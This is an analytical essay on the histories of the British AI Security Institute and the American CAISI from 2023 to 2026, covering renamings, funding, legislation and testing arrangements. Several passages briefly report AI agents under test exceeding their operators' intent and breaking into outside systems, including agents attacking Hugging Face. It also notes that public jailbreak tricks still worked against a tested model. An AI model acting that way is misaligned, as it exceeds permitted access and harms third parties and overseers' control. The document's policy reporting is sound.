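Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He gave his reasons ten days later in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said the team's work concerned chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counted as bias.

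The word "always" is an exaggeration. The institute's founding paper covered four subjects, one of which was harms to society, including biased outputs. When the chair of the Commons committee asked in November 2023 whether bias was a safety risk, Clifford said it was. But Kyle was right about where most of the effort had gone. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, as saying that its focus had been on security "from the start". The pre-release tests that TIME described a month before the renaming dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and models that act on their own.

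Some of the work did change. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and agreed to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the national security agencies. Eight months later Baroness Lloyd, a government minister in the Lords, listed its subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Bias and other social harms were no longer on the list. That autumn Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, replaced Ilott, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took this as confirmation of the focus on national security. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, read the renaming as a turn towards using AI in defence (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025). The new partnerships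 are some evidence for that, but most of the testing stayed the same. A year after the renaming, the institute's red team was still trying to get chatbots to provide anthrax recipes.

The institute's work changed so little that the new name needs another explanation. *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government press release reproduced by the defence trade body ADS, promised that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and so encourage its use and economic growth, but the government could have promised that under the old name. Kyle's remark about freedom of speech is more revealing. It does little to explain the institute's work on biological weapons, but it makes sense if part of his audience was in Washington. Donald Trump had just returned to office, many Republicans were hostile to bodies of this kind, and the British institute depended on American companies for its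 models and on an American partner for joint tests. In the same statement, Kyle praised US companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

This is an inference that neither Kyle nor his officials have confirmed. If it is right, relations with Washington explain the name and its timing, but the testers' existing skills did more to shape the work.

### A start-up inside a ministry

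The institute describes itself as a research organisation inside government that its founders designed like a start-up. This meant it had an outside chair, senior staff from AI companies, up-front funding and direct access to Downing Street. Legally, it was an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The organisational-routines account would first explain the taskforce by its host's habits, but DSIT had few to pass on because Sunak had created it only in 2023. The taskforce instead followed a practice British governments had developed since the pandemic of meeting emergencies with a small team built around one of the prime minister's priorities, most famously the vaccine unit. Some of the same people moved from one team to the next. Nate Burnikell worked on the COVID-19 taskforce, a supply chains unit and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees before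 he became the AI taskforce's head of safety, according to his official biography, UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. One career and one acknowledged model don't prove much, but they identify a specific routine, as the account requires.

The arrangement let the institute work quickly. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. In May 2024 the institute released a free tool for testing models, and businesses and other governments adopted the tool.

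Working quickly also caused problems. In the summer of 2026 the institute had to report an incident of its own, in which an AI agent under test, deliberately given internet access by the testers, went beyond what its operators intended. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It was now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which sets much of Britain's guidance on computer security. The testing team had avoided heavy procedure but was now adding some after a failure, much as Allison would expect.

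The Commons business committee had difficulty arranging a meeting with the institute. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the committee had asked for one in July and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away. He complained that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The summer break and a change of director may account for part of the delay.

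### The law that did not come

When British politicians talk about legislation for the institute, they may mean an act that establishes the institute in law, one that requires developers to submit their models for testing, or one that creates a regulator that can stop a model's release.

In January 2025 the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. It also agreed that AI needed its own legislation, in its reply to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which the committee published on 10 January as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). The government would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon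 recorded that the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers, so the promise did not include a power to compel them.

The commitment faded over the following months. On 31 March, when an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute, the junior technology minister Feryal Clark still spoke of a clear "ambition" to legislate (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). On 18 July, asked directly whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, she did not say yes or no. She called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, for instance, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicines. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in October.

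In May 2026, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) set out 27 bills for the new session of Parliament, one of them a draft. One bill covers cyber security and another aims to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation", but none is on AI, and the speech does not mention the institute. A week later Narayan told MPs that the government was making AI development responsible through the institute, a growing industry of private testers, and regulation at the point of use (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

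*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces regulation at the point of use to the "pro-innovation" strategy that the Conservatives had settled on by 2022. Mian defended the policy to MPs in 2023. Labour won an election promising something firmer, but within a year its ministers were giving the same answer. This is the best evidence in the British case for the organisational-routines account, since the ministry's established position outlasted both the government that adopted it and the manifesto that contradicted it. The answer also did not address the question, because ministers said that existing regulators should handle "most" AI systems, while the institute tests the few that Mian had identified in 2023 as the gap.

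The other likely reason is economic growth. DSIT had to attract AI companies as well as guard against their products. In 2026 OpenAI pulled out of a large British data centre project, blaming regulation and energy costs, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Ministers who were courting such investments had a motive to put off rules the investors might dislike. Putting them off was a rational choice if the whole cabinet made that trade-off, or a bargain if the officials responsible for growth prevailed over those responsible for safety. Ministers would have said the same things in public in either case.

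Concern for growth does not explain well, however, why the government failed to give the institute a statutory footing, because that would have cost the companies nothing. Ministers seem to have tied this promise to the larger one of binding rules, so when the bill on those rules stalled, the institute's clauses stalled too. No one in government needed the clauses urgently, since the institute was still funded without an act and ministers could still change it as they liked.

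The incidents of summer 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, reopened the question of a bill on frontier models, but Narayan's statement on 7 September contained no plan for one. He argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, and he looked to cyber security rules for improvements. But he also told Parliament that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards, and stricter duties for potential victims would do little to make a developer contain its agents.

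In October Narayan went further, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He proposed amending the cyber security bill already before Parliament so that organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

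By then, pressure for a law was coming from several directions. Parliament's human rights committee had called for an AI bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced one to prohibit superintelligent AI, though Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get far without government support. The most detailed proposal came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Byrne's committee praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but listed ten gaps around it. Under voluntary cooperation, it noted, there is no guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the institute judges a model riskier than the company does. The committee wanted a bill in the next session and a regulator with the power to stop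 a release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the committee would keep this regulator separate from the institute.

A decision in Washington suggests that a British law would have helped secure the institute's access to models only up to a point. Some time before October 2026, the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from the newest American models. The British institute later regained access and resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. While it lasted, the ban weakened the institute on one of the most important indicators, though nobody in London had decided on it. Parliament could not have overruled the ban. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain,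 but companies might respond by selling the model elsewhere.

### New ministers, an old founder and more money

Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister on 20 July. Burnham removed Liz Kendall as technology secretary, abolished her post and dissolved DSIT, most of which went into a new business department. Narayan, the junior minister for the institute since September 2025, became the first AI minister with the right to attend cabinet. He now worked from both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

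In August Henry de Zoete, the adviser who had helped Sunak create the institute, became its new director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Starmer's government had already brought him back in March as a part-time civil servant advising on AI and investment, even though he had been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign and an associate of leading Conservatives (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). Burnikell, another veteran of the taskforce, became chief strategy officer, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ.

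Within two months, the institute had lost its ministry, its senior minister and its director. On the bargaining account, the upheaval mattered because of who gained from it, namely one of the institute's founders and a minister who already knew the institute. In October, before the Budget, the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

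The rational-policy account also predicts an increase. In May the institute had published results from its hacking tests. From late 2024 onwards, the tasks that the best models could be relied on to finish had become twice as long every five months. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A government that responds to evidence would spend more at the next budget, and the UK government did. But the explanations are hard to separate because the attack and the change of prime minister came in the same month.

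The way the government divided the money slightly favours the rational-policy account. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts the AI security package at more than £415 million. Less than a third went to the institute. A biosecurity initiative received £165 million, a centre for finding software vulnerabilities £70 million and the first phase of a national cyber defence system £60 million. If the money had mainly reflected the influence of the institute's friends, the institute might have received more of it. Most of it went towards dangers that had shown up in testing and recent incidents. However, ministers who each wanted a project of their own could have produced a similar list.

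Industry did not visibly oppose the institute's funding. techUK had asked for it in a submission to the Treasury and called the result a "welcome win". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand the threats. The goal of growth had probably helped to keep binding rules from becoming law, and it was now a reason to fund testing.

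## United States, 2023 to 2025: created in a standards agency, kept under a new name

The Biden administration announced the American institute in November 2023. Like the British institute, it had no statutory basis, but it had much less money. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. But the institute stayed in the same agency with the same budget, and kept testing models for many of the same dangers.

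### From a promise to an institute

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test the security of their systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) lists biosecurity and cybersecurity among the risks but does not commit the companies to giving any government agency access to unreleased models.

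Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 until January 2025, describes a broader promise. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk he gave two months after leaving, he says that the companies agreed to let the government test their newest models, and that the administration created the institute to design and run the tests (Reich, 2025). Reich took no part in the negotiations, so the text is better evidence of what the companies promised, but he knew firsthand what his colleagues thought their job was. He doubted the companies needed much persuading, because government tests let them say that someone else had checked their models and might protect them from liability after a disaster.

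Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the commerce secretary, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely. NIST also had to produce guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and on measuring capabilities that could cause harm. The section that assigns these tasks does not mention an institute. The Commerce Department announced one to support the work two days after Biden signed the order, during the Bletchley Park summit. The order therefore did not create the institute, although journalists later wrote that it had. As a result, when Trump revoked the order, he cancelled the instructions without closing the institute.

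In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained the choice of NIST to host the institute by pointing to its long history of developing standards. NIST also had a closer precedent. Since 2017 it had tested facial recognition software that developers submitted voluntarily, and ranked it by how accurately it identified people of different sexes, ages and races, as Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes. The institute used the same arrangement, in which companies volunteered their products for NIST to test and nobody had the power to ban them. Methods for measuring how much a chatbot could help a bioterrorist, however, were much less developed than those for testing facial recognition.

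Biden could have chosen the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, to host the institute. The same order told that department to build tools for testing whether AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and a government worried only about weapons might have put the institute there. The Commerce Department's plan was wider, including standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and suited NIST better. Raimondo had also helped to secure the companies' promises in July, according to her department's press release, so she had grounds to claim the subject for her department. The release is weak evidence of her influence, though, because her own department issued it, and it does not show whether anyone else wanted the institute.

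The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had been a key contributor to the executive order. Having a technical agency as its host and a politically connected director helped the institute get started, but Republicans later used her White House connection against it.

### Money found elsewhere

Congress provided no new money for the institute. For fiscal 2024 it cut NIST's laboratory research budget from $890 million to $857 million, and NIST took the institute's funding out of what was left. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the official then in charge of NIST's programme coordination office, put the transfer at up to $10 million, a little over 1 per cent of the research budget. In the same year Congress raised funding for community projects, which only passes through NIST's research account, from $62.5 million to $222.8 million.

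Four senators, two from each party, had asked for $10 million for the institute in January, according to Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute got that amount, but not as additional funding. Reich described its money as "couch change" left over in the department's budget. He thought one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, since Stanford kept paying him while he was on loan. In the summer of 2024, the team had about 20 to 25 people.

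NIST itself was short of money. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told the House science committee in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring and cut back on students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Taylor's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, praised NIST's work on AI but worried that extra duties would distract it from its core programmes. This was an argument against adding to the institute's work that did not depend on whether AI was dangerous. Locascio said it would be "very, very tough" without additional money for the institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024).

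Biden asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal 2025. Congress did not agree a normal budget for that year. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's funding arrangements to the end of September, according to a letter to appropriators published by Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group. The simpler explanation for why the sum stayed the same is that Congress copied last year's figures because it couldn't agree on new ones. The rational-policy account also fits if Congress thought AI testing was worth only $10 million.

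### Two agreements and two reports

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlined the terms, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST did not release the agreements themselves, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), so outsiders couldn't check how early the testers would get a model or what they were free to publish.

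They published two reports that year. The first, on 19 November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tried to break its safeguards. The upgraded model had improved in every area, but publicly known tricks for getting round the safeguards still worked. The second report covered OpenAI's o1. The testing took place before deployment, but the report appeared on 18 December, thirteen days after OpenAI released the full version. o1 did better than the comparison models on some tasks and worse on others.

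Reich worried that people would mistake such reports for endorsements. The staff repeatedly said that they did not certify models as safe, because they looked at only a few risks.

In October 2024 Biden also gave the institute a formal role in national security policy. His memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made it the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. According to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the institute had to test at least two frontier models within 180 days and report to the national security adviser. These duties helped the institute more than the executive order did, because the next administration also cared about national security.

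### The bill that most people supported

In 2024 the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the institute in law. Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker were among the cosponsors. More than 45 organisations wrote in support, warning that without such a body the United States could lose the lead in setting AI standards to other countries (Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote that summer.

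Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, led the opposition. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he said the bill would make permanent a "radical" institute run by "White House political officials and members of big tech". He also objected that NIST's guidance on generative AI treated misinformation, environmental effects and social bias as serious risks, and that NIST was preparing the standards other agencies would use to regulate. In the platform they adopted that July, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

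Cruz's first complaint had some merit, since the institute's director had come from the White House. His complaint about social bias was about work done elsewhere in NIST. He proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year ban on anything resembling Biden's order, but no other senator supported him. By December his lack of support mattered little, because Republicans had won the election and Cruz was about to become the committee's chair. He and a few colleagues kept the bill out of the larger package that had to pass before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Republicans had little reason to accept a Democratic-led compromise a few weeks before taking control.

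Young promised to bring the bill back and said, "I'm happy to call it something else." The House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, already left the word "safety" out of its title (Future of Life Institute, *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, 2024). Six months before the Trump administration renamed the institute, its supporters in Congress were therefore ready to change its name to keep it.

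### January to March 2025: a threat nobody had aimed

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued his own, directing his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to identify actions taken under the old order that hindered American dominance in AI. Agencies would then have to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, and the institute was an obvious candidate.

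The more immediate danger came from a personnel rule. On Trump's first day, the government's human resources office issued a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. The institute was so new that virtually all its staff were on probation. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, called the memo an "existential threat" to the institute. The office later added a paragraph saying that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone, but at the end of February Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) still described the institute's staff as bracing for dismissals.

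This episode fits the organisational-routines account because the administration could have lost its whole testing team to a general rule about new employees, without anyone deciding that testing was worthless.

Kelly and a few others left early in the year. Reich said in March that they had gone voluntarily, that most of the people hired under Biden were still there, that he knew of no decision to cut the institute, and that no company had withdrawn from the voluntary arrangement. He had first-hand knowledge until he left on 17 January, and he said that his account of the following two months relied on what he had heard from outside.

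### The arguments for closing it and for keeping it

People who wanted the institute gone could make a reasonable case. It came from an order that the newly elected president had just repealed. Companies already tested their own models, and the evidence of danger was mixed. Brookings, which wanted to keep the institute, cited a 2024 RAND study that suggested chatbots might give would-be bioterrorists no more help than the internet does. Some critics dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. Others in Washington believed, as Ball put it, that the institute was trying to make AI "woke" or censor its output.

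Ball disliked much of Biden's AI policy, which made him a useful defender of the institute. He agreed that Biden's people had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction. But he could find no document from the institute that he would call woke, and he thought the charge fitted its parent agency, NIST, much better. He thought the institute's staff worried mostly about catastrophes, which the companies had begun to worry about too. OpenAI had just written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic thought its next model might need stricter safeguards. Ball argued that the government would need to understand such dangers whatever it decided to do about them, so if it closed the institute, it would have to build another.

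The Brookings article made a similar argument but differed on which risks were real. It dismissed runaway AI as a distraction from weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. It also argued that customers would avoid American products they could not trust, so testing would help the industry's sales. Both articles defended the institute but not its name, and the Brookings article considered the phrase "safety institute" a misnomer.

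The case for keeping the institute seems stronger on its merits, though merits alone rarely save a small agency. The RAND finding concerned the models of its day, and a $10 million institute is a cheap way to find out when such a finding no longer holds. The institute had no power to hold back a product, so closing it would have freed companies from very little.

### What changed in June

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security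 standards". Carvao (2025) found this somewhat contradictory in an article the next day.

The complaint is a weak explanation for reforming this particular body. The institute could not regulate anyone, and its two reports on models covered biology, hacking, programming and safeguards and did not address what opinions a chatbot may express. Lutnick's words make more sense as a rejection of Biden's whole approach to AI. They seem to have been aimed at listeners who would have been annoyed to hear that he was keeping part of it.

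| | Under Biden | After Trump took office, to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Standards and tests for safety and security; authentication of AI-generated content; research on emerging risks and known impacts | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; voluntary standards; assessment of foreign models and of international competition; opposition to foreign rules that burden American companies |
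| Host and budget | NIST, up to $10 million a year | NIST, $10 million a year |
| Staff | About 20 to 25 in summer 2024 | Director gone; most staff still there in March 2025 |
| Agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic, with the texts withheld | No known withdrawals by March 2025; Lutnick's department planned further voluntary agreements |
| Published tests | One Anthropic model and one OpenAI model | Chinese models |

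Some of the wording hardly changed. Biden had made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with developers for voluntary testing. In Lutnick's version, CAISI was industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the old mission under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) stressed the greater attention to AI's commercial potential. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick kept the old tests and added commercial and diplomatic tasks.

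In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy Trump had requested in January. It gave CAISI the lead role in working with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. CAISI would also look for hidden flaws in adversaries' systems and examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. Under the plan, NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. The administration thus addressed Cruz's complaint by changing the guidance of CAISI's parent agency, and it expanded CAISI's own duties.

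CAISI's published work followed the new priorities. In September it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones and were less secure, and in November it issued another report on Chinese AI, as MeriTalk noted. The contrast with the two reports of late 2024 might mean that officials no longer wanted to publish unflattering results about American companies. Equally, the companies might have preferred to get those results in private, or a small team might have been busy with the models its superiors had asked about. Only the first explanation would mean that the institute had lost freedom to publish. The clear loss in 2025 was in leadership. Otherwise the administration mainly redirected the institute, replacing the tasks it dropped with others of comparable weight.

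### Why they kept it

Competition with China explains the new tasks best. Two days after Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek published a report on R1, a model that seemed to match OpenAI's o1, and on 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China now had a reason to employ people who could examine a Chinese model closely, and it already employed some. Lutnick's list fits this goal because it includes a search for backdoors in foreign systems, which he would not have needed to request if he had wanted only to placate the institute's supporters.

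The same goal does less to explain why the institute survived the spring. If its skills had become so valuable in January, it is odd that in late February its staff still expected to be fired. It is also odd that the administration did not give the institute more money, unless other agencies were doing the more important tests. Trump's stated aim of American dominance in AI would also have justified closing the institute if his advisers had thought that testing slowed companies down.

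The organisational-routines account explains those months better. Congress kept funding the agency that housed the institute, the institute's staff had tests to run, and the companies had signed agreements. All of this continued by default while the new administration was busy elsewhere. An official seems to have copied the wording about a primary point of contact from an earlier document, although Lutnick may simply have wanted the same function. But NIST's routines gave the institute little protection. Republicans had originally been annoyed by NIST's work on bias, and the government's usual way of cutting new staff nearly emptied the institute. NIST's background in measurement also gave no reason to send its scientists abroad to argue against foreign regulation.

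The bargaining account is most convincing as an explanation of the new name. Members of Congress had been willing to drop "safety" since 2024, and Britain had dropped it in February 2025. Technology companies wanted to keep the tests, which helped them without being able to impose requirements on them. Reich said in March that the institute's narrow focus on national security had been helpful, and he hoped the new administration would be as interested in biological weapons and cyberattacks as the old one. He traced this way of presenting AI risk to about a decade earlier, when advocates stopped talking about human extinction and began showing security officials demonstrations of biological threats. He could not name anyone who had planned the change. If he is right, much of the change in presentation that helped the institute in 2025 happened before the institute existed.

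The supporters also gained an ally in the White House when Ball, who had recommended keeping the institute, joined its science office in the spring of 2025. He worked on the Action Plan, which put his recommendation into practice. This placed him close to the July decision, but it does not show that he persuaded Lutnick, who had announced his own plans seven weeks earlier. MacKenzie credited support from both parties, industry and the public, but his organisation had helped run the campaign to make the institute permanent and had an interest in believing that the campaign had worked.

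Krasner's objection, that presidents don't have to bargain with officials they appoint, is weaker here because a president rarely thinks about a body of two dozen people. If DeepSeek had never released R1, Lutnick would probably still have had to do something about an office that had Republican supporters but a name chosen under a Democratic president. Renaming it would still have been the easiest course, though he might not have given it Chinese models to test. If the institute had had no supporters in Congress or industry, its work might still have survived because of R1, but the intelligence agencies or the Department of Energy could have taken it over. An account by someone who was in the Commerce Department between March and June 2025 would help most in deciding how much the supporters mattered, because during those months Lutnick or his staff chose to reform the institute rather than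 close it.

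## United States, 2026: a contest over who tests frontier models

In 2025 the American institute was renamed CAISI but kept its budget and most of its work. The administration kept it open and funded again in 2026, but between April and November it lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took the lead in judging which models are dangerously good at hacking. Meanwhile, models were becoming more capable of doing harm, and OpenAI was urging officials to strengthen the centre.

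Trump's orders are public, but journalists learned about the motives behind them mostly from anonymous officials, who may have been on the losing side.

### A director for four days

In April, Collin Burns, a well-regarded researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's new director. The White House removed him four days into the job, Transformer reported. Some officials, none of whom spoke on the record, attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times.

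One part of the administration probably chose Burns, and a more powerful part objected. A cautious government might reasonably have removed him because he would have been in charge of testing his former employer's models and those of its competitors. But the people who hired him must have known where he had worked, so a government acting as a single decision-maker would have rejected him before he started.

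Chris Fall took over the centre and resigned after a few months. In November it still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, was running both, according to the Associated Press.

In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that should have strengthened it by adding to its existing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. The Commerce Department gave no explanation when the announcement disappeared from its website. Neither the Journal nor Transformer reported that anyone had cancelled the agreements.

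The removal may have happened because the officials drafting the order did not want CAISI to present itself as the government's tester just before they gave part of that job to someone else. Secrecy is a poor explanation, since an attacker learns nothing useful from the news that a company has agreed to testing.

### An order that left CAISI out

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after a postponement in May (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, but one section sets up a new way of testing models.

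Under that section, officials develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Trump gave the job to the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency). They must consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

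The NSA's director then decides which models are covered. The order's list of officials to consult on that decision omits the commerce secretary and the director of NIST. CAISI, which was already testing models for cyber risks, does not appear in the order.

Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. The order also cannot be read as letting officials require a licence to release a model. An earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days rather than 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Bargaining had therefore shortened the period in the developers' favour. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*,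 found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, so most of the bargaining was probably over by then.

The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House as National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and advise other agencies in private. The White House had also just published a national security memo with a section on AI threats that named security officials but not CAISI.

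Both the news of the halt and the claim that it put the centre's future in jeopardy came from unnamed people. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and that the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, denied any conflict and said the whole administration was "working closely together". The motives are disputed, but the halt is well established. Transformer and the Associated Press also reported it, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

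### Decisions made without the testers

By July the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A testing body exists to inform such decisions, but Transformer found that CAISI had been only peripherally involved in them.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally imposed the controls on Anthropic. Fall had reportedly heard a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline. Politico's list of officials in the first discussions of Mythos included Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the head of export controls and several White House aides, but not Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

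Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models. A deputy director of the National Economic Council argued for terms friendlier to industry, closer to the views of David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. Transformer attributed the outcome to a fight for influence among people the president listened to.

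Transformer was arguing for a stronger centre, so it had some reason to stress how little influence the centre had. But it cited public documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with these models, which credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less, or the companies may have kept its findings private at the government's request. Transformer also mentioned reports that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing standards the White House was preparing.

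### August to December: a framework, a name and a Force

The June order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing scheme. In August an official said they had finished it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for choosing trusted partners.

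Trump took more interest in AI that autumn, although he repeatedly called warnings about the technology a "hoax". A series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests had alarmed the public. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

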